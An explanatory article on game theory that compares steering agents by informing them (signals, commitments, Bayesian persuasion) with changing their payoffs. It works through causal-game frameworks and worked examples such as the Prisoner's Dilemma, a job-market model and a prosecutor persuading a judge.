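# Influencing Agents Before They Decide, Compared with Changing Their Payoffs

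## What is the difference between informing an agent and changing its payoffs?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several decision-makers do. These decision-makers, or agents, may be bidders in an auction, firms that share a building, drivers on a road network or computer programs that learn by trial and error. Often an outside party, the designer, wants the agents to choose differently but has to leave the choice to them. The designer can intervene in two broad ways. A pre-decision intervention changes what an agent observes, believes or expects of the others before it chooses, but doesn't change its payoffs, which are what the outcomes are worth to it. A payoff intervention changes those payoffs through a payment, a tax, a penalty or, for a learning program, a rewritten reward function. Both are ways of steering, which means making an outcome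 the designer has chosen occur, or occur more often, while the agents still decide for themselves. However, the two don't work in the same games.

### The parts of a game

In the standard definition, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of actions. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) sets out this definition for engineers. The payoff is a number that measures how good the combination is for that agent. It can be in units other than money, such as travel time for a driver choosing between a 30-minute route and a 25-minute one. Economists often call the payoff "utility", while researchers who train learning programs tend to call it "reward", as *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) does.

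A strategy is an agent's plan for choosing. When all agents move once and at the same time, a strategy is either an action or a set of odds for picking at random among actions. The agent can't see what the others will do, so it acts on a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to their actions and to any facts about the world it is unsure of. The theory assumes that agents are rational: each picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by those probabilities. It also usually assumes that every agent knows the game and can reason about it as well as the theorist can, which is a demanding assumption for real people.

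An agent's payoff is u(a, b) when it plays a and the others play b. Action a is a best response to b if u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every alternative a′. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing only its own. A dominant action is a best response to every b, and it is strictly dominant if u(a, b) > u(a′, b) for every a′ and every b. An agent has to know or guess b to find a best response unless it has a dominant action. In that case, a designer who changes only the agent's guess about b gives the agent no reason to act differently.

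### Two firms in a warehouse

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how to steer groups of learning programs. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they illustrate their work with a game between two logistics companies that run robots in a shared warehouse. Each company can optimise its use of space or prioritise speed. In each cell below, Company A's payoff comes first.

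| | B optimises space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A optimises space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A prioritises speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. If both companies prioritise space, either company's payoff would fall from 9 to 6 if it switched to speed. If both prioritise speed, either company's payoff would fall from 5 to 3 if it switched to space. Both companies prefer (9, 9), but a company that expects its neighbour to prioritise speed does best by doing the same.

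How sure does a company have to be? Let p be the probability that A assigns to B optimising. Then A expects

- 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p from optimising space, and
- 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p from prioritising speed.

Optimising is at least as good when 3 + 6p ≥ 5 + p, which gives p ≥ 2/5. At exactly 2/5, A is indifferent because both actions are worth 5.4. (There is therefore a third equilibrium, in which each company optimises with probability 2/5, but it leaves both far below 9.) The threshold is low enough that a company with no idea what its neighbour will do, and so with p at one half, would optimise.

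Suppose A is more pessimistic and puts p at 1/4. It then expects a payoff of 4.5 from optimising and 5.25 from speed, so it chooses speed. A designer who wants A to optimise can change this choice in three ways.

The designer can inform A by showing it the delivery note for B's racking. Suppose a company planning to optimise always orders new racking, while a company planning for speed orders it one time in three. Among twelve companies like B, A would expect three to be planning to optimise, all of which order racking, and nine to be planning for speed, three of which order it. Half of the six companies that order racking are therefore optimisers. A's belief that B is planning to optimise rises from a prior of 1/4 to a posterior of 1/2, which is past the threshold, so A switches. The delivery note is a signal in the technical sense, meaning something an agent observes before choosing that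 may depend on the state of the world. The same signal could also have lowered A's belief. If A had learned that B ordered nothing, it would have been certain that B was planning for speed.

This calculation treats B's plan as a fact to discover, like the weather. In a real game, B is also guessing about A, and B's plan may depend on whether B thinks A has seen the delivery note. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva) describes information as working through two channels: agents' beliefs about the state of the world, and their beliefs about one another's beliefs, called higher-order beliefs.

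Alternatively, the designer can arrange for B to commit first, where A can see it. Suppose B bolts its racking to the floor. A's belief rises to 1, and A compares 9 with 6 and optimises. B does better by committing to space, which gets it 9, than by committing to speed, since A would then follow and B would get 5. This arrangement changes the order of play and what A knows when its turn comes, but leaves every payoff in the table the same. Liu and colleagues credit Hammond and colleagues with a formal tool, the pre-policy intervention, for analysing what happens if some agents commit to a policy before the others decide.

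The designer can instead give A a bonus of b for optimising, whatever B does. Optimising is then worth 3 + 6p + b to A, and the threshold drops from 2/5 to (2 − b)/5. At A's pessimistic belief of 1/4, any bonus above 0.75 is enough to make A optimise. A bonus above 2 makes optimising strictly dominant, because even if A were certain that B was going for speed, optimising would give it 3 + b, while speed would give it only 5.

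So a signal or a commitment moves A's belief across a fixed threshold, whereas a payment moves the threshold and leaves the belief unchanged. The designer has to know roughly what A believes to choose a good signal or a small bonus. A bonus above 2 works whatever A believes, but the designer needs enough money to pay it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the warehouse, the designer's job is easier because both companies already want the outcome the designer wants and lack only the confidence to pursue it. The designer has no such advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in the field. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by giving evidence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

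| | Second suspect cooperates | Second suspect defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First suspect cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **First suspect defects** | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the second suspect cooperates by staying silent, the first gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets −2 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant for the first suspect, and the same is true for the second. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, with payoffs (−2, −2), although both would prefer (−1, −1).

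The same calculation gave a threshold in the warehouse example, but there is none here. If q is the probability that the other suspect cooperates, cooperating is worth −5 + 4q and defecting is worth −2 + 2q, so defecting is better by 3 − 2q. Learning that the other suspect is more likely to cooperate narrows this gap but can't close it. Even if the other suspect makes a visible, unbreakable commitment to stay silent, which raises q to 1, defecting is still better by one year. But a penalty on defection worth more than three years would make cooperating better at every q.

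This assumes that the suspects know what sentences they face. If they don't, learning the sentences could change their choice, which makes informing them easier to confuse with changing their payoffs.

### Borderline cases

If a suspect wrongly believes that staying silent will lead to ten years in prison, and a lawyer corrects the figure, the suspect's expected payoffs change. On the usual definitions, though, the lawyer has not made a payoff intervention. *Information Design*, a survey of the field by Bergemann and Morris (2019), splits a game under uncertainty into two parts. The "basic game" consists of the actions, the prior over the possible states of the world, and a utility function that gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions and state. The "information structure" specifies what each agent learns about the state. News about payoffs belongs to the information structure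 because it changes how likely the agent thinks each state is, but not the payoff in each state.

*Static Information Design*, a set of slides by Bergemann and Morris (2016), gives the example of a firm that can invest or not. Investing pays −1 in a bad state and some amount between 0 and 1 in a good state, say 0.9; not investing pays 0. If the two states are equally likely, investing is worth −0.05 on average, so the firm doesn't invest. If the firm learns that the state is good, the expected payoff of investing rises to 0.9 and it invests. A subsidy of 0.1 would also get it to invest, by raising the two payoffs to −0.9 and 1.0 and the average to 0.05. But the subsidised firm still doesn't know the state, so it invests in bad states as well as good ones, while a fully informed firm without a subsidy invests only in good ones. An intervention changes an agent's payoffs if, with the state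 held fixed, the same actions would give the agent a different payoff. The subsidy does this and the news doesn't.

Defaults and reminders fit neither category well. A pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out offers the same funds on the same terms as one they have to opt into. A reminder to vote contains nothing the voter didn't know. A textbook rational agent who could switch without effort or expense would behave the same with or without them. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists three ways to influence behaviour: incentives, information, and technology, which means making an outcome easier for the decision-maker to achieve. It classes some nudges as technology, such as teaching drivers to open the car door with their right hand so that they turn and notice passing bicycles. Defaults and reminders seem to belong near these nudges, since they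 work through effort and attention, which the standard model leaves out. In practice, they usually also change payoffs or convey information. Opting out may take an afternoon of paperwork, which is a small payoff change, and employees may read the default as their employer's advice, which makes it a signal.

Designers of learning programs can deliberately combine informing an agent with changing its payoffs. Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy for the warehouse, the pre-strategy intervention, gives Company A an additional input before it decides. But they implement it with an intrinsic reward, which is added to the reward for the task, so the intervention also changes payoffs.

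Removing an option changes the game. If the landlord's lease forbids A to prioritise speed, the remaining payoffs stay the same but A has only one action left, which has the same effect as a prohibitive fine. A designer can also change the rules without a ban or a payment. In an example that Chremos and Malikopoulos borrow from the economist Eric Maskin, a parent wants two children to be happy with their shares of a cake but doesn't know how either child sees the pieces. The parent has one child cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

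However, the lease changes the rules only for A. B keeps both of its actions and all of its payoffs, and it optimises because it now knows what A will do. A public bonus to A of more than 2 affects B in the same way, but a secret bonus would not change B's expectations, and so would not change its choice. Whether an intervention counts as informing or as changing payoffs therefore depends on which agent is being considered.

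Economists use the term "mechanism design" for changes to both rules and payments. Myerson's *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) traces the approach to Leonid Hurwicz, who asked in 1972 what incentive people have to report truthfully what they know. His successors came to treat choosing an institution as choosing a game for its members to play. Taneva's *Information Design* (2015) added a second way of creating incentives, choosing what agents observe, and Bergemann and Morris adopted her name for it. In their slides, a mechanism designer holds the information fixed and designs the rules, while an information designer holds the rules fixed and designs the information. In their survey, they add that information design is, strictly, a special case of a broader mechanism design in which the designer may control both outcomes and information. Zhang and Zhu extend the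 comparison to learning programs, likening the engineering of reward functions to mechanism design.

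## How do causal models of games separate the two kinds of intervention?

A payoff table records what every outcome is worth but not what an agent knows when it chooses, so it can represent a bonus but not a delivery note. To represent both in one model, some researchers draw the game as a graph. Koller and Milch introduced this format, the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003). In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues turned MAIDs into causal games, which can also be used to work out what would happen if an outsider changed something.

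### The job market as a graph

Hammond and colleagues explain their framework with a job-market example that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker who knows whether she is hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer her a job, using an automated system that has information about her education but not her temperament. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5. Going to university lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

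The MAID for this game has five nodes. The worker's temperament is a chance node, her education and the firm's offer are decision nodes, and each side's payoff is a utility node. Arrows into a decision node come from whatever the agent knows when it decides, so one arrow runs from temperament to education and another from education to the offer. No arrow runs from temperament to the offer because the firm doesn't know the worker's temperament. Arrows into a utility node come from whatever the payoff depends on. The firm's payoff depends on the worker's temperament and the firm's own offer.

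The modeller specifies the probabilities at the chance nodes and the payoffs at the utility nodes, while the agents choose the decision rules at the decision nodes. A decision rule gives the probability of each action for every combination of things the agent might observe, and an agent's policy is the set of its decision rules. Once every decision node has a rule, the MAID is an ordinary probability model that determines each agent's expected payoff.

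Let q be the probability that the firm gives to an applicant being hard-working. Hiring is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 and rejecting is worth −q, so the firm hires if q is at least 1/3. Hammond and colleagues assume that half of all workers are hard-working, which means the firm would hire an applicant it knew nothing about. They find three kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone who didn't go. The worker's average payoff is 5.
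- Lazy workers never go and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. The worker's average payoff is 4.
- Everybody goes, because the firm hires graduates and would reject a non-graduate at least two times in five. The worker's average payoff is 3.5.

The firm averages 0.5 in all three, so from its point of view the education is wasted.

Game theorists more often draw such games as trees that branch at every move, but these trees can become unmanageably large. In an example from Koller and Milch, a road is being built past many plots of land, and each owner decides what to build after seeing only the plots just before theirs. The tree grows exponentially with the number of owners, while the MAID grows linearly. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that trees still suit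 some asymmetric games better, such as one that ends immediately after one opening move but continues for many turns after another.

### Whose rule does an agent need to know?

Koller and Milch also used the graph to work out which agents have to think about which others. They say that one decision relies on another if changing the other's rule, with everything else held fixed, can stop a best rule for the first from being best.

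Reliance can run in only one direction. In one of their examples, a woman considers poisoning a neighbour's tree because it blocks her view of the ocean. The neighbour can't see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. She needs to know his rule for calling the doctor, since it affects whether the tree will die. He doesn't need to know her rule for poisoning, because he can see the tree's condition, and in the model the cause of the sickness doesn't affect the tree's chances of survival. A relevance graph has one node per decision and an arrow for each such reliance.

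An agent that sees what another agent did may still need to know the rule behind that action. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees only the bet. The second player can learn about the card from the bet only if they know which cards the first player bets on. Similarly, the firm can treat a degree as evidence of hard work only if it knows who gets degrees.

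Hammond and colleagues extend this idea from decisions to the whole game. Their mechanised graph gives every node in the MAID an extra parent, which they call its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, and the mechanism of a chance or utility node is a parameter node that holds the probabilities or payoffs. They draw an arrow into each decision-rule node from every mechanism that could affect which rule is best.

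In the job market, the firm's best rule depends on its own payoffs, the share of hard workers and the worker's rule. The worker's best rule depends on her own payoffs and the firm's rule. Because she knows her own temperament, the share of hard workers affects her best rule only in extreme cases. For example, if there were no lazy workers, any instruction for lazy workers would count as best, since nobody would follow it. Neither side needs to know the other's payoffs once it knows the other's rule. Each rule depends on the other, so the arrows between them form a loop. Such a loop can have several solutions, and this one does.

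A mechanised graph represents an agent's knowledge separately from its payoffs, with the knowledge in the arrows into its decision node and the payoffs in the parameter node attached to its utility.

### Before or after the agents choose their policies

A MAID becomes a causal game when its arrows represent cause and effect, so that changing a node can affect only what lies downstream of it. Seeing that a worker went to university is then different from sending her there. Her education may be evidence that she is hard-working if she chose to go, but not if someone sent her.

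Unlike ordinary causal models, games have agents who may hear about an intervention and change their plans. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if the agents know of it before they choose their policies, and post-policy if it comes after they have chosen, when they can't adapt.

Suppose someone sends every worker to university without the firm's knowledge. This intervention is post-policy, so the firm keeps whatever hiring rule it had. If the rule is to hire graduates, the worker's average payoff is 3.5. But in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate, and its rule may be to reject them. The worker then pays for university and gets no job, for an average payoff of −1.5.

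Suppose the government makes a pre-policy intervention by announcing that a lottery will send half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. The firm realises it can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree, so it goes back to its prior of one half and hires everybody. The worker's average payoff is 5 − (0.5 × 1.5) = 4.25. If the government ran the same lottery in secret, her average could be as low as 1.75, because the firm might still be rejecting graduates, or non-graduates, for reasons that no longer applied.

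"Pre-policy" describes when the agents learn of a change, whatever sort of change it is. Suppose everyone is going to university and the government imposes a tax worth 5 on each graduate. If it announces the tax in advance, going to university is never worthwhile, since even a hard worker who was sure of a job would get 5 − 1 − 5 = −1. Nobody goes, the firm hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff rises from 3.5 to 5. If the government reveals the tax only after graduation, everyone has already gone, and the average falls to −1.5. Both are payoff interventions, but the announced tax is pre-policy and the surprise tax is post-policy.

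A pre-policy intervention is therefore not the same as a pre-decision intervention, which leaves payoffs unchanged. According to Hammond and colleagues, whether an intervention is pre-policy or post-policy depends on what agents know when they decide, not on the order of play. A tax that parliament passed years ago is still post-policy for a worker who hasn't heard of it. For game trees, Hammond and colleagues use "pre-strategy" and "post-strategy" instead. Liu and colleagues later called their own method a "pre-strategy intervention".

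### Four building blocks

Hammond and colleagues work through only the cases in which everyone knows of an intervention or nobody does. In practice, one side often knows more. The worker may have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework to cover these cases. They build every intervention out of four primitive ones:

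1. Fix an ordinary variable, by replacing whatever normally sets it. Sending all workers to university is an example. The replacement can depend on different things from the original, so adding or deleting an arrow also counts.
2. Fix a mechanism, such as a payoff function, the share of hard workers or a decision rule.
3. Add a variable, such as an aptitude test.
4. Remove a variable.

The main ways of influencing an agent fit into this list.

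| What the designer does | What changes in the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs an agent | A new arrow into its decision, or a new node with an arrow into its decision | The firm sees the worker's temperament or her test result |
| Pays or taxes an agent | The parameter node of its utility | A tax on graduates |
| Has an agent commit | Its decision-rule node, which is now fixed | The firm binds itself to hire every graduate |

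A commitment can change what other agents do only if they can see it. If the firm committed in secret, workers would behave as before.

Mishra and colleagues' first theorem is that the four primitives are sound, meaning each is a genuine causal intervention, and complete, meaning every causal intervention is some combination of them. Completeness is easy to prove, because one game can be turned into another by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one and attaching the new rules of choice. The theorem doesn't guarantee that breaking a complicated reform into primitives will be short or informative.

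Their second theorem covers any set of interventions, where each agent may know about any subset of them. Under the theorem, there is always an ordered sequence of primitive interventions in which, for each agent, the game at some step is exactly the game that agent sees when choosing its policy. The proof constructs the sequence one agent at a time. It applies the changes that one agent knows about, then undoes them and applies the changes that the next agent knows about, and so on.

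This gives a procedure for predicting the result. Each step finds an equilibrium of the current game, fixes the policies of the agents who will learn of no further changes, and then applies the next batch of changes. The intervention is post-policy for an agent whose policy is fixed before any changes are applied, and pre-policy for an agent whose policy is fixed after all of them. The same tax can therefore be pre-policy for the worker and post-policy for the firm.

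### Hiding the worker's education

Mishra and colleagues show why a designer often cannot change what an agent knows without changing something else in the game, though the table might suggest otherwise. Suppose a regulator hides education from the firm by deleting the arrow from education to the offer. The payoffs stay the same, but the firm no longer needs to know the worker's rule.

The worker's rule mattered to the firm because it determined how much a degree revealed about temperament and how often the firm would meet graduates and non-graduates. Both effects depend on the firm seeing her education, so deleting that observation removes both, along with the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule in the mechanised graph. The firm now has only its prior of one half, and hires everyone. University lowers the worker's payoff and can't affect her chances of being hired, so she doesn't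 go. She gets 5, and with these numbers the firm still gets 0.5. Hiding the information also rules out the equilibrium in which every worker goes to university even though the degree makes no difference.

Mishra and colleagues call an intervention "incentive invariant" if it doesn't change which mechanisms can affect each agent's best rule. Hiding education does change this, so it is not incentive invariant.

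Passing this test guarantees less than its name suggests. If the regulator shows the firm the worker's temperament and leaves education visible, the firm will hire hard workers and reject lazy ones whatever their education, so the worker again has no reason to go to university. Behaviour may change completely, yet every arrow between the mechanisms remains. The worker's rule still counts as relevant to the firm's, but only because it determines which combinations of temperament and education never occur, and any response the firm plans for those combinations is optimal. On Koller and Milch's stricter definition, which considers only what the firm should do given what it sees, the firm no longer relies on the worker's rule.

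A designer can stop the firm's rule from depending on the worker's rule in two ways. The designer can dictate the firm's rule, for instance by making the firm reject everyone, but Mishra and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of mechanism design, which leaves agents to make their own choices. Or the designer can fix the worker's education, which makes it useless as evidence and leaves the firm free to respond. Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring how robust a dependence is by the smallest number of variables a designer would have to change to break it, which is one in this example.

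Deleting an arrow can also do harm, as in Hammond and colleagues' model of UK home insurance. Insurers were charging existing customers more than new ones, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, proposed to ban the practice. The model has two insurers and one customer, and uses figures from 2013 to 2018. A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer. About 72% of customers will switch if they save more than the £38 it costs them to do so, and the rest never switch. Without the ban, each insurer charges new customers £206 and existing ones £244, the most it can charge before those willing to switch leave.

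The ban deletes the arrow from "whose customer is this?" to each insurer's price. In the graph, an insurer that isn't allowed to act on a fact looks the same as one that doesn't know it. The insurers respond by charging everyone £288 and £250 respectively, because they would rather exploit the customers who never switch than compete for the others. The customer's average gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also cuts the cost of switching to zero, which changes the customer's payoffs, both insurers charge £224 and the gain rises to £72. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. They don't report what cheaper switching would do without the ban, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the ban.

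### A reward that only one prisoner knows about

Whether players see a payment can matter as much as the payment itself. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the prison sentences from the table above. A sadistic designer wants the prisoners, Alice and Bob, to serve as many combined years as possible. In the ordinary game, both defect and the total payoff is −4.

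The crude method is to raise the sentence for mutual defection from two years each to three. Both prisoners still defect, and their total payoff becomes −6. Announcing the change makes no difference, because the longer sentence doesn't alter either prisoner's best response.

The other method is a reward. The designer changes the payoff for mutual cooperation from −1 each to 0 each, so that both would go free, and tells only Alice. If Alice thinks Bob will cooperate, she now gets 0 whether she cooperates or defects, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium of the game she sees, alongside mutual defection. Bob still sees the old game, where defecting is strictly dominant, so he defects. Mishra and colleagues assume that Alice tosses a fair coin between cooperating and defecting. Half the time she cooperates while Bob defects, for a total of −5, and half the time both defect, for a total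 of −4. The expected total is −4.5, which is 0.5 lower than without the reward, even though the reward would add 2 to the total if both cooperated.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the coin toss. Let q be the probability Alice assigns to Bob cooperating. With the reward, cooperating is worth −5(1 − q) to her and defecting is worth −2(1 − q). Defecting is better by 3(1 − q), so the two choices are equally good only if she is certain that Bob will cooperate. If she has any doubt, she would defect, and the total would stay at −4. The result also requires that she not know Bob hasn't heard about the reward, since otherwise she would expect him to defect.

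The example would be more robust if mutual cooperation gave each prisoner a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Alice would then strictly prefer to cooperate whenever q was above 3/4. If she was that confident, she would cooperate every time, Bob would defect every time, and the total would be −5.

Mishra and colleagues give two ways to arrange the original example. The designer can change the payoffs and hide the change from Bob, or can deceive Alice by announcing the change to her and reversing it before Bob chooses. The results are identical because Bob defects either way and the designer never has to give the reward. By the definitions used here, the honest version is a payoff intervention and the deceptive one is a false signal, but both work entirely through what Alice expects.

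### What the modeller has to know

All these calculations require a correct graph, so the modeller has to know which variables exist, what causes what and what every agent can see. Hammond and colleagues list methods for learning a game's graph from data as future work. They also assume that every agent knows the parameters, including the other agents' payoffs. To model a suspect who is wrong about the sentence he faces, the modeller has to make the sentence a chance node that the suspect can't see, and give him odds for it. If a lawyer then tells him the truth, the modeller adds an arrow from that node to his decision.

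The modeller also has to specify how agents choose, usually by assuming that each plays a best response to the others. The framework allows other assumptions, such as agents settling for a nearly optimal policy, but it doesn't help the modeller decide which one fits a given person or program. Even if agents are perfectly rational, the answer is often a range, as it was for the worker sent to university in secret.

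Finally, Mishra and colleagues say that their procedure is computationally intractable in general, as is almost any inference in networks of this kind. They expect such algorithms to be practical only when the graph is sparsely connected and there are few agents and actions, citing *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023). Their examples have two agents with two actions each, and they leave tests on larger games to future work.

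## When can a signal change the choice of a single agent?

A single agent doesn't have to predict what other agents are planning, so the only belief that matters is its belief about the state of the world. The designer can influence that belief by choosing what the agent observes. Economists call a designer who influences the agent only in this way a sender.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked when a sender can gain by choosing what information a rational agent receives, if she knows that he chose it for his own benefit. In their model, the sender first commits publicly to a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. The agent sees the signal that the rule produces, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that is best for her. The sender can't pay her, and he can't change or withhold the signal once it exists.

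### The prosecutor and the judge

In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the result in full.

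Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" result. The probability of guilt after that result is exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent and she acquits them, so she convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

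The prosecutor hasn't fooled the judge, because she knows the error rate and allows for it. But the investigation doesn't help her either, since she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

In the model, the judge is indifferent at a belief of 0.5 and then does what the prosecutor wants. This assumption matters little, because a prosecutor who aimed for a belief of 0.51 would still get convictions in about 59% of cases.

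### Beliefs have to average to the prior

The prosecutor can't choose an investigation that makes the judge more suspicious on average. If she expected the result to raise her estimate of guilt, she should have raised it already. Let μ₀ be the prior and τ(μ) the probability that the signal leaves the agent with posterior μ. Then

Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. The judge's belief becomes 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The delivery note in the warehouse example also met this condition, because it moved Company A's belief from 1/4 to either 1/2 or 0 with equal probability.

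They also prove that this is the only restriction. For any set of posteriors that average to the prior, some signal produces them. To leave the agent with belief μₛ, the sender sends signal s in state ω with probability

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) × τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω).

The probability of a "guilty" result is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones.

A sender never needs more signals than the agent has actions. If two results would both lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor can merge them and the judge will still convict. Each signal is then a recommendation, and it must satisfy an obedience constraint, which means that following it is best for the agent given what it reveals. If the prosecutor recommends convicting all the guilty and a share f of the innocent, the judge obeys only if 0.3 ≥ 0.7f, which again gives f ≤ 3/7.

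### Finding the best signal on a graph

Bayes plausibility lets the sender choose a set of beliefs first and work out the signal afterwards. With two states, he can do this by drawing a graph.

1. Plot the sender's expected payoff against the agent's belief, assuming that she takes her best action at each belief. The prosecutor's graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from there on.
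2. Pick a point on the graph on either side of the prior and join the two with a straight line. A signal that leads to these two beliefs gives the sender the height of the line at the prior, because the same weights average both the beliefs and the payoffs.
3. Find the greatest height that any such line, or the graph itself, reaches at each possible prior. These heights form the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. The prosecutor's envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and is flat after that.
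4. Read off the envelope's height at the actual prior, which is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The ends of the line, at 0 and 0.5, are the posteriors to aim for, and the formula above turns them into a signal.

The sender's gain is the gap between the envelope and the graph at the prior. Suppose the agent has two actions and switches to the one the sender wants at a belief of t. If the prior μ₀ is below t, the sender can get that action with probability at most μ₀/t. A judge who convicted only at 0.9 would convict at most a third of defendants. In the warehouse, where Company A's prior was 1/4 and its threshold 2/5, the best signal would make A optimise with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 for the delivery note. The note was more reliable than it had to be, and would have worked best if half of the companies planning for speed had ordered racking, instead of a third.

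The judge is certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the verdicts when she convicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that similar features appear in most games of this kind. If she were acquitting some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could move them into the "guilty" group, which would add convictions and make the label more convincing. If she strictly preferred to convict, he could add a few more innocent defendants to the group and she would still convict. A car salesman can use the same method by telling some customers frankly that a car isn't for them, which leaves the others just keen enough to buy.

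### When no signal helps

A signal can't help the sender if the envelope touches the graph at the prior. The simplest case is an agent who already does what the sender wants, such as a judge whose prior is above 0.5. More generally, a signal can't help if the sender could learn nothing that he would want the agent to know.

A signal also cannot help the sender if the agent's best action is the same in every state. Suppose the judge would lose her job for convicting anyone, so that she prefers to acquit even the guilty. Acquitting is then best for her in every state, so it gives her the highest expected payoff at every belief, and she always acquits. The prosecutor's graph is flat at 0, and so is its envelope. If a sender's payoff also depends on the state, his graph may slope, but it is still a straight line and its envelope is the same line. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude this case by assuming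 that every action is best at some belief. Each suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma is like this judge, because the suspect's best action is the same whatever the other suspect chooses.

That assumption also excludes a less obvious case, in which an action beats each alternative in some state but is not the best choice at any belief. Suppose the judge can order a retrial, which is worth 0.4 to her whether or not the defendant is guilty. She prefers a retrial to convicting an innocent defendant or acquitting a guilty one, each of which is worth 0. But whatever probability she assigns to guilt, either convicting or acquitting has an expected value of at least 0.5, so no evidence will get her to order a retrial.

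Sometimes information would change what the agent does, but the sender is better off not providing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician wants a policy that matches the state ω, a number between 0 and 1. The lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the state affects what he wants. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they want. If α is above 1/2, the lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, he does best to fund nothing. The target ω* doesn't affect this choice, because the average loss it causes him is the same under every study, so even a lobbyist with an extreme target may fund a study that reveals everything.

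Outside such cases, signals usually help the sender. If the agent has a finite number of actions and there is something the sender would want her to know, he can gain from a signal at almost every prior. An agent who strictly prefers her current action will keep to it after slightly bad news, so the sender can balance a chance of very good news against bad news that doesn't change what she does. The gain may be tiny, though, if she has many actions.

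### What the sender loses without commitment

If the law didn't require the prosecutor to report the result truthfully, he would say "guilty" even after an "innocent" result. The judge, knowing this, would ignore him. Her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit everyone, including defendants whose guilt he had established beyond doubt, so his conviction rate would fall from 60% to 0.

Game theorists call messages that cost nothing and that nobody can check "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an informed sender can still convey something this way, but only roughly: he in effect reports an interval that contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum*, repaired an error in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

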